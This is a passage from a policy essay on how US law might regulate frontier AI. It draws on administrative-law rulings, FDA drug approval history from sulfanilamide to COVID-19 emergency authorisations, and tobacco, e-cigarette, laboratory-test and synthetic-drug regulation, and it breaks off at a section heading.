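From 1935, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six Supreme Court justices overruled the decision that had allowed this and held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss the leaders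 of dozens of similar commissions at will too. The Federal Reserve's governors kept their protection in a separate ruling that day.

An AI commission that issued and enforced binding rules would almost certainly come under the president's control as well. The president could replace reluctant commissioners to get a safeguard adopted, or could stop work on it. The White House had already extended its review of new rules to many independent agencies in 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to be exempt from that review, but an AI commission could no longer count on such an exemption to save time.

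Congress can still make it harder for one party to dominate a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority large enough to need a vote from the other party. It warns that such rules could also prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. That would be a serious drawback for an agency meant to deal with sudden hazards.

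### Two imagined AI statutes

Suppose Congress passed one of two laws. The first creates an agency and orders it to "keep artificial intelligence safe" by any necessary measures.

The second applies to frontier models, defined by training computation, and lets the agency revise the definition as technology changes. It lists three risks: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. If the agency finds, in writing and with evidence, that a model poses a substantial risk of one of these, it may suspend the model's release or use for 90 days.

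| Issue in court | "Keep artificial intelligence safe" | Named models, risks and powers |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from Congress | A clear goal, but no limit on which systems, harms or remedies the agency may choose | Probably sufficient |
| Meaning of the main terms | Judges decide the limits of "safe", leaving the agency some discretion | The agency defines "frontier model" within limits set by Congress |
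| Suspension of a widely used model | Probably unlawful without clearer authorisation | Lawful if the evidence supports the finding |
| A hazard nobody foresaw | Covered on paper | Not covered unless it creates a listed risk |

The first law might survive a nondelegation challenge, since the Supreme Court has upheld standards as loose as "public interest". But the agency could affect most of the economy, and the Court expects Congress to give more guidance when it grants such broad powers. Judges would probably leave the statute in place and block the suspension, much as they did with OSHA's standard.

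The second law resembles powers that courts have accepted, such as the power to ban new drugs temporarily, which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress could close most of the remaining gap by adding "any other risk of comparable severity" and defining severity as, say, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Lawsuits would then mainly be about the evidence on a particular model. Congress can define an agency's powers and limits this precisely without predicting which tests or safeguards will work.

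Two former FCC officials, writing for Brookings, doubt that Congress could pass a law that clear. They took part in the negotiations over the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and recall that its ambiguities were essential to winning votes. If they are right, demanding clarity could delay the statute. Yet the Court upheld a provision of that same act in *Consumers' Research*, so a bill can apparently leave many disputes unresolved and still be clear enough about an agency's main powers.

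### Licensing AI models

A licensing law would go further than a power to suspend, because developers would need permission before acting. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines licences for training a model, releasing its weights (its parameters) and offering access to it over the internet. It concludes that licensing would require a new statute because of the major questions doctrine, and that courts would probably accept a licensing system authorised by Congress.

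Much of their analysis concerns the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They think it probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to write, but not its weights. Even where it applies, the government may require a license if the law includes four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. The need for clear standards is another reason to avoid a law that only orders an agency to keep AI safe, because a licensing law that gives officials unlimited discretion can violate the First Amendment even if the delegation of power to them is valid.

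A judge might treat a test for bioweapon instructions as a restriction on what a model may express. The government would then have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher infer from this ruling that the government could act against an AI risk before anyone is hurt, but they expect judges to find the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons more convincing than the risk of loss of control.

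Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would need to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Evidence of such a threat may not exist until a disaster has happened.

Mark and Scher think administrative procedure is the largest obstacle to licensing, because agencies may be too slow for AI. They also expect an AI licensing system to be more flexible than earlier ones, but a new statute would not guarantee that. Licensing changes who is harmed by delay. If a developer needs approval to release a model, the model stays off the market while the agency investigates. This protects the public, but it also holds back safe models.

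Supporters of a stricter nondelegation doctrine would object to giving an agency this much power. In his concurrence in *Slaughter*, Gorsuch argued that Congress may consult experts and leave details to others, but must itself make the laws that govern private conduct. He warned that a president who controls every agency could combine their powers against a business he dislikes. A president could easily abuse a vague AI safety power by calling a critic's model unsafe. Gorsuch added that Congress would struggle to take such powers back, because the president could veto the bill.

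Kavanaugh had given the opposite view of the history in *Consumers' Research*. He wrote that Congress has delegated broad discretion since 1789, and that in 1794 it let the president impose shipping embargoes whenever he thought public safety required them.

Gorsuch's warnings are good reasons to limit an AI agency's powers and to give them an expiry date, so that a president cannot keep those powers by vetoing a repeal. They are weaker reasons to make Congress list every hazard. Even under his approach in *Gundy*, Congress could forbid the release of any frontier model that substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, and leave the agency to test which models do so. Congress would also need a clause covering "any other risk of comparable severity" for hazards nobody foresaw, but that clause would be more vulnerable under his approach because the agency would have to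 decide which dangers to regulate.

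## Medicines: sulfanilamide, thalidomide and emergency authorisation

US drug law has protected people from dangers that Congress never listed. Since 1938, companies have had to submit evidence that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged whether that evidence is good enough. This broad requirement replaced a much narrower law, which failed badly in the autumn of 1937.

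### The elixir of 1937

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not ban harmful medicines. The FDA could not stop the sale of even a lethal drug if the drug met its own standard of strength and was not mislabelled, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a legal history written soon after the 1938 act passed.

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Massengill tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September.

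*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the search that followed. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October and assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the case. They recovered 234 of the 240 gallons, and patients had drunk the rest. The legal history counts at least 73 deaths, while *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* gives 105.

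The FDA acted within days, but it had a legal basis only because the product happened to be misnamed. "Elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and the product contained no alcohol, so officials could seize it for misbranding, and did so 25 times. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to ensure its recovery.

### What Congress put in its place

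Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 Act for about five years. Their earlier bills would have let the FDA seize a drug for being dangerous, but according to the legal history, it is "quite possible" that the disaster would have happened anyway. None of those bills made a company ask permission before selling a new drug. After the deaths, Senator Copeland proposed requiring companies to obtain an official finding that a drug was "not unsafe for use", unless experts already generally recognised it as safe.

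President Roosevelt signed a version of this into law on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports from Tulsa. The section on new drugs took effect that day, a year before most of the act. Congress could move this fast partly because the rest of the bill was ready. Apple growers nearly defeated the bill by persuading a House committee to let any of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The agriculture secretary, whose department then included the FDA, said he would rather keep the old law than accept this, and Congress weakened the provision. A legislature's delay can vary a great deal, since Congress had gone five years without passing the bill before the disaster and then passed it within nine months.

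The U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required a company to file an application with the drug's ingredients, manufacturing methods, proposed label and full reports of its safety investigations. The government had to refuse the application if the company had not tested the drug "by all methods reasonably applicable", if the results did not show that it was safe, or if there was too little information to tell. The statute did not define which injuries made a drug unsafe. Companies had to use new tests as scientists invented them, without any change in the law.

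The same act contained a specific rule. Medicines containing any of 17 named narcotic or sedative substances, or certain derivatives, had to carry the warning "May be habit forming". An early draft would have let officials add new substances to keep the list current, but Congress removed that power. A sedative invented later would probably be missing from the list, but its maker would still have to show it was safe.

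The new system had two weaknesses. First, an application took effect automatically on the 60th day unless the government objected or extended its review, which could last up to 180 days from filing. Second, once a drug could legally be sold, the burden of proof passed from the company to the government, which could suspend the drug only by showing, after a hearing, that it was unsafe or that the application contained a false statement.

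### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954, and by about 1957 the drug was on sale in Europe as a sedative. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had started that August. She recalled in an FDA oral history that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be "a very easy one" for a newcomer.

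Filing the application started the 60-day clock. A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey reviewed it separately, and any one of them could hold it up. If they found gaps, they had to list them in a letter to the company before the deadline. The company then collected more data and resubmitted, which gave the reviewers another 60 days. FDA historian John Swann explains in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that Kelsey's requests reset the clock several times. If she had missed a deadline, Merrell could have started selling the drug at once. Staff checked on the 59th day that a letter had gone out, and Kelsey understood that the agency had once failed to send one in time.

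All three reviewers found problems in the first round. The chemistry was incomplete. The pharmacologist noted that animals absorbed very little of the drug, so the lack of harm from large doses was less reassuring than it looked. Kelsey thought many of the clinical reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies.

In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it to her. She asked for more evidence and began to wonder about the drug's effects in pregnancy, since a fetus might be exposed for months and other drugs had recently been found to harm newborn babies. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It offered to put a warning on the label but would not run a new study. That September it brought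 its own clinical investigators to a meeting with the FDA to argue for approval, but they stopped criticising the agency when they realised that nobody had the data on pregnancy.

On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide in Germany because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its own application on 8 March 1962. The FDA had held the drug back for 18 months without formally refusing it. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the toll at more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

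Kelsey described her objections as largely theoretical, because they rested on the absence of evidence that the drug was safe, and she did not predict missing limbs. The statute's broad wording helped, since it let her ask about a kind of harm it did not mention. But the burden of proof mattered at least as much. If the FDA had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, it probably could not have done so until late 1961 or 1962, because even specialists in birth defects were slow to accept the link.

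Luck also played a part. Kelsey suspected that Merrell had filed a weak application because it expected no trouble. With a stronger application or a less persistent reviewer, thalidomide might have gone on sale months before anyone connected it with birth defects.

### Why Congress changed a law that had worked

Merrell had already sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, using an exemption in the 1938 Act for drugs under investigation. The company told many of them that the drug would soon be on the market and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA knew of only 30 or 40 of these doctors. It later traced about half of the American cases of birth defects to Merrell's supplies and the others to pills the mothers had obtained abroad.

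Getting the drug back from the doctors was slow. Merrell's first warning, in December 1961, went only to the investigators named in its application. The FDA asked for the full list of doctors in April 1962. On 20 July, nearly eight months after the news from Germany, officials reported to the agency's commissioner that the recall was complete.

When newspapers reported all this, a long fight over drug reform ended almost immediately. Congress unanimously passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which became law on 10 October 1962.

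| | 1906 Act | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell a new drug | Not needed | Automatic after 60 days unless the government objects or extends its review | Express approval needed |
| What the company must show | Nothing | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Grounds for stopping sales later | Adulteration or a false label | Proof that the drug is unsafe, or a false application | New evidence that leaves safety or effectiveness unproven, among others |
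| Trials on patients | No controls | Exempt under agency regulations | Agency may require animal tests and records first; patients must usually consent |

The amendments removed both weaknesses of the 1938 Act. A drug now stayed off the market unless the FDA approved it, and the company's evidence had to remain convincing after approval. The health secretary could also suspend a drug immediately if it posed "an imminent hazard to the public health", and hold the hearing afterwards. Congress left many details of drug trials to regulations, which the FDA issued in 1963.

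### Emergency authorisation in 2020

Requiring "substantial evidence" of effectiveness slows approval, which is a serious problem in an epidemic. In 2004 Congress therefore gave the FDA power to authorise an unapproved product once the government has declared an emergency. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks, as the FDA (2020) explained in a letter about malaria drugs. Officials can revise or revoke an authorisation when these conditions no longer hold.

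The FDA used this power for the first US vaccine against COVID-19. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied on 20 November 2020 with results from a completed large trial (Oakes, 2020, *Pfizer files EUA for COVID vaccine; FDA sets adcomm for 10 December*). An expert panel voted 17–4 in favour on 10 December. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). The legal step took only three weeks of the almost eleven months between the first announced US case and the authorisation. Most of that time went on developing and testing the vaccine.

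The FDA used the same power to make a much worse decision about hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that President Trump had promoted on 19 March. A federal health agency asked for an authorisation on 28 March, and the FDA granted it the same day for certain hospital patients. The evidence was mainly laboratory experiments, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a non-randomised French study of 20 patients. By June a large randomised trial had found no benefit, FDA reviewers thought the recommended doses were too low to affect the virus, and doctors were still reporting serious heart problems. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days.

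BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* reports that the agency took more than six weeks to revoke them after first raising safety concerns. That is slow for an emergency, but much faster than passing a new statute would have been. The two decisions applied the same legal test but differed in the quality of the evidence and perhaps in political pressure. A low standard of proof lets an agency act quickly whether or not it is right.

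| Safeguard | First public evidence | In force | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evidence required before sale | 11 October 1937 | 25 June 1938 | 8½ months |
| Thalidomide kept off the US market | November 1961, for birth defects | Already in force | Zero |
| Stricter controls on drug trials | November 1961 | 1963 | More than a year |
| First COVID-19 vaccine authorised | 21 January 2020 | 11 December 2020 | Almost 11 months |
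| Hydroxychloroquine authorisation revoked | FDA's first safety concerns, spring 2020 | 15 June 2020 | More than 6 weeks |

The vaccine fits this measure only loosely, because the authorisation allowed people to use a product but did not require anyone to do anything. That probably also made it safer from legal challenge, since a company that receives an authorisation has no good reason to sue. OSHA's emergency power also existed before the pandemic, but OSHA used it to impose duties on employers, who had good reason to sue.

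### The cost of making drugs wait

The main objection to requiring approval is that people suffer or die while a useful drug is under review. These people are harder to identify than those injured by a bad drug, so a regulator is likely to hear less about them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs reaching the US market by more than half. A fall of that size is hard to dismiss, although some of the missing drugs might not have worked and promising compounds may have become scarcer for other reasons.

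Kelsey recalled that the thalidomide application filled four volumes, each about as thick as a city telephone directory, and that later applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes or more.

Even the emergency route involved some delay. Fortune's *Pfizer’s COVID-19 vaccine is first to win U.S. approval* (2020) observed that Britain had "raced ahead" of the United States, where hospital admissions and deaths were soaring. The British regulator had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States did. Because the vaccine had already been through a large trial, waiting was less useful than it would have been with hydroxychloroquine.

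The balance between the harms of delay and of mistaken approval is different for catastrophic risks. Delaying a drug's approval hurts the patients who need it, but that harm stops once the drug is approved. Mistakenly approving a very dangerous product could cause enormous harm before anyone can withdraw it. This favours requiring approval before release for the most dangerous products, though not for every product in an industry.

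### Would approval suit AI?

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for frontier AI, based mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft types. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computation would need authorisation before training. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. The developer could release the model only if the results satisfied the regulator. The regulator would have few models to assess, and developers would have to share what they know about them.

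Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI. A drug is a clearly defined product, whereas a developer can keep modifying a model and other companies can build on it. The possible harms are also deeply uncertain, and some could spread from one system or user to others. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, but they thought governments would first need better tests and more experience with other kinds of AI regulation.

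The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, agrees that the boundary is a problem. If the AI market includes every company that develops AI for its own use, it includes the retailer Walmart. A compute threshold narrows the scope but can miss risks that depend on how people use a system. The institute still sees control over market entry as the source of the FDA's strength. Large technology companies can treat a fine as a routine expense, but a drug company cannot sell a drug without approval.

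The FDA's funding also creates a risk of capture. By one 2022 estimate, fees from companies that apply to the FDA pay for 65% of its work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to use them. An AI regulator that supervised only a few very rich companies could become even more dependent on them, so Congress would do better to fund it from general taxation.

The thalidomide case supports Carpenter and Ezell's point about testing. Kelsey could say what was missing because doctors already knew how to run a proper clinical study. Tests of dangerous AI abilities are much less mature. A regulator that had to refuse any model with "insufficient information" about its safety might have to refuse nearly all the most capable ones or accept weak evidence. *Certified Safe* recognises this difficulty and makes improving evaluations one of its three urgent recommendations. Wording like "all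 methods reasonably applicable" would at least raise the standard automatically as tests improved.

Approval at the point of sale would also leave a gap like the one that let Merrell supply 1,000 doctors. Developers can use a powerful model internally, or give it to selected partners, long before they release it. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among its main enforcement problems, which is one reason it would start regulating before training. Acting early matters even more when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. FDA inspectors recovered nearly all of the elixir by following order slips and questioning salesmen, but no regulator could collect every copy of a file that thousands of people had downloaded.

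## Cigarettes, e-cigarettes and laboratory tests: stretching an old definition

The 1938 drug law let the FDA judge a new product by a broad standard, but only if the product counted as a drug. The definition covered any product, apart from food, that was "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and Congress used much the same words for medical devices. Nicotine affects the brain, but for decades the FDA told Congress that it had no power over cigarettes unless the seller made health claims for them.

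### Cigarettes under the drug law

The Federal Trade Commission, which has a broad mandate against unfair and deceptive business practices, acted first. On 11 January 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report on the deadly effects of smoking, and seven days later the commission proposed a compulsory warning. Its final rule, issued that June, would have made companies state on packs and in advertisements that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases" from 1 January 1965, less than a year after the report. Congress asked the commission to wait, then overruled it in 1965 with a law that required a milder warning on packs, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and stopped agencies from requiring anything stronger.

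The FDA changed its position in August 1995, when it proposed rules to keep children from smoking. LSU Law's *Reading a case closely*, an annotated copy of the later Supreme Court judgment, records that the proposal drew more than 700,000 submissions, the most in the agency's history. In the final rule of August 1996, the FDA classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. It argued that manufacturers "intended" nicotine's effects because everyone knew about them, most smokers wanted them and companies designed cigarettes to provide an active dose. The rule banned free samples, most vending machines and sales to anyone under 18, and it restricted advertising.

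Tobacco companies sued. In 1997 a trial judge accepted that the FDA could regulate tobacco but suspended most of the rule, leaving the ban on sales to minors in force. An appeals court ruled in 1998 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed by 5–4 in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*.

Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, assumed for the sake of argument that nicotine could fit the definition and looked at what would follow. The law allowed the FDA to keep a drug or device on the market only if it was safe for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so it would have had to ban cigarettes. The agency answered that a ban would be dangerous too, because addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal and turn to a black market. O'Connor replied that the statute required the FDA to weigh a product's benefits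 to its users against its risks to them, not to decide whether the public would be better off with the product on sale.

She also relied on the six laws on smoking and health that Congress had passed from 1965 onwards. These covered matters such as labels and advertising, and Congress wrote all of them on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. Throughout that time, the FDA had said it lacked authority over cigarettes, and Congress had rejected bills to grant it. O'Connor inferred that the later laws had "effectively ratified" the FDA's old position. She doubted that Congress would delegate such an important decision "in so cryptic a fashion", an argument that later developed into the major questions doctrine.

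Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the FDA had disclaimed authority mainly because it could not then prove what manufacturers intended. This is a serious objection to the majority's approach, because evidence about a hazard often arrives late, and an agency that admits it lacks proof may have that admission used against it decades later. But Breyer's reading would have left the FDA with a statute that fitted cigarettes badly, since it was written for products meant to benefit people.

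Congress took nine years to replace the lost authority. The Tobacco Control Act of June 2009 required the FDA to reissue most of its 1996 rule, which took effect in June 2010, almost 14 years after the agency first adopted it. The act also gave the FDA a test designed for tobacco, so the agency no longer has to treat a cigarette as safe in order to regulate it. A company that wants to sell a new product must show that doing so would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and the FDA weighs the people likely to start using tobacco against those likely to stop.

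### E-cigarettes and the power to add

The 2009 act immediately covered cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and it let the FDA add any other "tobacco product" by rule. Clissold (2016), in *FDA's Final Deeming Regulations Covers all "Tobacco Products"*, explains that such a product had to be "made or derived from tobacco" and intended for human consumption. E-cigarettes, which heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine extracted from tobacco, met this definition but were not among the products the act initially covered.

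The FDA first tried to regulate e-cigarettes under the old drug law, stopping imports as unapproved drug-delivery devices. In July 2009 it announced that its laboratory had found carcinogens in e-cigarette cartridges and, in one sample, diethylene glycol, the poison in the elixir of 1937. But in December 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *Sottera v. FDA* that the agency could regulate e-cigarettes only as tobacco products, unless the seller made therapeutic claims. To do that, the FDA had to add them to the list of products covered by the tobacco law.

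The FDA announced in April 2011 that it would do so, but took three more years to publish a proposal. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Finalizes Tobacco Products Rule* (2016) dates the proposal to 25 April 2014 and the final rule to 10 May 2016, after the agency received 135,000 comments. Meanwhile, the share of high-school students using e-cigarettes rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 16% in 2015, according to the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey.

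The rule took effect in August 2016. It banned sales to under-18s and made it illegal to sell a new e-cigarette without FDA authorisation. However, the FDA let existing products stay on the market while companies prepared applications, and in 2017 it postponed the main application deadline to 2022. Youth use peaked in 2019, when 5 million young people reported using e-cigarettes, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025). That year a court found the postponement unlawful, and companies eventually had to apply by September 2020. After the *Sottera* ruling, the FDA therefore took almost six years to bring the rule into force and another four to make companies apply for authorisation of existing products.

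The 2024 figure was 1.63 million, or 5.9% of students. Enforcement probably contributed to the fall, but Congress also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, and the pandemic soon closed schools.

The rule survived challenges in two appeals courts. In 2019 one upheld the requirement that e-cigarettes be reviewed before sale. In 2020 the other rejected the argument that Congress had given away its legislative power by letting the FDA choose which products to add, because Congress had defined "tobacco product" and stated the act's purpose. The FDA had added everything that met the definition, not just e-cigarettes. This included, as Clissold notes, products that did not yet exist, so any company that later invented a new way of consuming nicotine from tobacco was covered from the first day.

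### Synthetic nicotine

The definition still depended on where the nicotine came from. In July 2020 the FDA told the maker of Puff Bar, a disposable e-cigarette in sweet flavours, to take it off the market. Puff Bar returned in February 2021 with nicotine that its maker described as synthetic. Synthetic nicotine has the same effect on a teenager as nicotine from a tobacco leaf, but it is not "derived from tobacco". By that autumn Puff Bar was the most popular brand among high-school students who vaped.

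The FDA could not use its power to add products, because the definition that limited this power did not cover synthetic nicotine. Congress closed the gap in March 2022, in a large spending bill, by extending the definition to products "containing nicotine from any source". The change took effect in April, 14 months after Puff Bar's return. Congress was therefore much faster here than the FDA had been with e-cigarettes. It helped that the amendment needed only a few words and could be added to a bill that Congress had to pass anyway.

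The new wording also has limits. By 2024 companies were selling vapes with 6-methyl nicotine, a close chemical relative of nicotine, and arguing that the act did not cover it. Even products that meet the definition can escape enforcement. In June 2026 a federal court in Florida stopped the FDA from blocking sales of one brand of synthetic nicotine pouches. According to Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says*, the judge said the agency had probably acted illegally by imposing expensive testing requirements without analysing their effect on small businesses.

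### Flavours and the FDA's changing standard

Once companies had applied, the FDA had to decide what "appropriate for the protection of the public health" meant for flavoured e-cigarettes. It came to require evidence that a flavoured product helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one, by enough to outweigh its greater appeal to children. Few companies had such evidence. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured and four menthol products but no sweet ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*.

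Companies complained that the FDA had changed its demands after they applied. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, but it did not decide whether the FDA should have used notice-and-comment rulemaking. Appeals courts have since disagreed on that question. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026), which covers the western states, ruled for the FDA. Nine days later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the FDA's standard for flavored e-cigarettes was a binding rule, illegally adopted without notice and comment. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) expects the FDA to appeal.

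This dispute matters for any regulator that approves products one at a time. Setting a standard through individual decisions is quicker than writing a rule and lets officials learn as they go. But if they apply the same test to every applicant, a court may decide that they have made a rule without consulting the public. An AI regulator could face the same challenge if it refused one model after another for lacking a particular safety test.

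Individual decisions were also slow in practice. The act gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but NicQuid, one of the companies in the Fifth Circuit case, applied in 2020 and was refused in May 2024, as shown in LAW.co's copy of the ruling, *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026). According to the ruling, when the FDA concentrated its enforcement on flavoured cartridges such as Juul's in 2020, young people switched to disposable e-cigarettes in the same flavours.

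A broad standard can also loosen without a change in the law. In May 2026 the FDA authorised its first e-cigarettes in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. Users must prove their age with an official identity document, and the device works only near their phone. The FDA (2026) called effective age checks an "additional way" for a flavoured product to meet the public health standard. This is a good example of a statute adapting, because Congress did not have to foresee that technology in 2009. But Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reports that an internal memo acknowledged the fruit-flavoured versions were not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones at helping smokers quit. The FDA had previously required such a benefit.

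The same month, the agency issued guidance that could let more unauthorised products onto the market. According to the Associated Press's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026), the decision surprised senior officials in the FDA's tobacco centre. Paediatricians, health groups and parents sued in July. In September the FDA said it would also review its rule on applications. Meanwhile, subsidiaries of two large tobacco companies criticised the agency in court for taking years over reviews while illegal imports sold freely.

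### Laboratory tests as medical devices

The FDA met a second defeat over an old definition in 2025. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and carries out, for example to look for a genetic mutation in a blood sample. The FDA had maintained since 1992 that these tests were medical devices, like the test kits that manufacturers sell, but it rarely enforced the requirements. As the tests became more complex and more widely used, treating them differently from kits made less sense. A wrong result can lead to the wrong treatment whoever designed the test. In November 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of tests that had harmed patients or might have done so.

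The FDA proposed a rule in October 2023 and made it final in May 2024, with duties to be phased in between May 2025 and May 2028. The rule covered about 1,200 laboratories and 80,000 existing tests. On 31 March 2025, five weeks before the first duties would have taken effect, a federal judge in Texas struck it down. He reasoned that a device is a physical object, whereas a laboratory test is a professional service, and that Congress had regulated laboratories separately in a 1988 law. The FDA did not appeal.

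The judge used the 1988 law much as O'Connor used the tobacco statutes. In both cases an agency relied on general words, and a later, narrower law counted against it. Laboratories could also point to February 2020, when many of them could not use their own COVID-19 tests until the FDA authorised them. The agency relaxed this requirement only at the end of the month. Greater power over tests would not necessarily have sped up the response to a new disease.

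### Choosing a definition

| Hazard | Definition in the law | First public evidence | Safeguard in force | Response time | Lasting response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine addiction | General: "drug" and "device" | May 1988, Surgeon General's report | February 1997, sales to minors only | Almost 9 years | 22 years, through a new statute |
| E-cigarettes | List with a power to add | July 2009 | August 2016 | 7 years | More than 10 years |
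| Synthetic nicotine | Closed: "derived from tobacco" | February 2021 | April 2022 | 14 months | 14 months |
| Unreliable laboratory tests | General: "device" | November 2015 | No duties ever applied | None | None |

The general definitions did worst, although their wording covered the hazard from the start. A general definition works better if the statute also provides remedies that suit everything it covers. Had the drug law let the FDA restrict a dangerous product without banning it, O'Connor would have lost one of her two main arguments. An AI law that covered every "unsafe" model but allowed only a ban would invite the same objection. Her other argument shows a risk in passing narrow AI laws one at a time, because courts may later read those laws as proof that older, broader powers do not cover AI. Congress can reduce that risk by stating in each new law that it leaves existing powers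 intact.

A closed definition gives companies certainty, but it also shows them what to change to avoid regulation. A compute threshold for AI models, like the phrase "derived from tobacco", describes how a company makes its product. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and get similar abilities with much less computation. Congress fixed the tobacco definition quickly, but it may not always have a suitable bill at hand.

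Closed lists can also block improvements. The 2009 act specified nine cigarette warnings and required the FDA to add pictures. A court rejected the agency's first set of pictures in 2012. Its second rule, in 2020, kept only two of the nine warnings and required 11 in total. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit found that the FDA probably had no power to require more than nine. Willett (2026), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, compared the list to a menu with a choice of nine side dishes, from which no diner would expect to order a tenth. The picture warnings were still not in force 17 years after the act.

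Listing products in the statute and letting the FDA add more was slow, but it held up in court and eventually covered a whole class of future products. Most of the delay came from rulemaking and from the FDA's reluctance to enforce the result, and a legislature can address both causes. It could let the agency add a product provisionally as soon as it finds a serious risk, with comments afterwards, and set a date after which existing products need authorisation. It should also define the outer limit of the agency's power by what a product does, so that changing an ingredient or manufacturing method does not exempt the product.

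## Synthetic drugs: lists of substances against a general ban on lookalikes

Puff Bar escaped the tobacco law by changing the source of its nicotine. Makers of illegal drugs have done the same for decades by changing the molecule. A chemist swaps or adds a few atoms, the new drug has much the same effect, and a law that lists drugs by name does not cover it. The *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), from the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), calls this a "reactive replacement strategy".

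European countries reported 50 new psychoactive (mind-altering) substances in 2025, about one a week, according to Euronews (2026). That is roughly half the peak of about 100 a year in 2014 and 2015. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) monitors 1,050 such substances in total, Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one a week* reports. They include 95 synthetic opioids that have appeared since 2009, according to EUDA's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market*.

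### Adding drugs to the list

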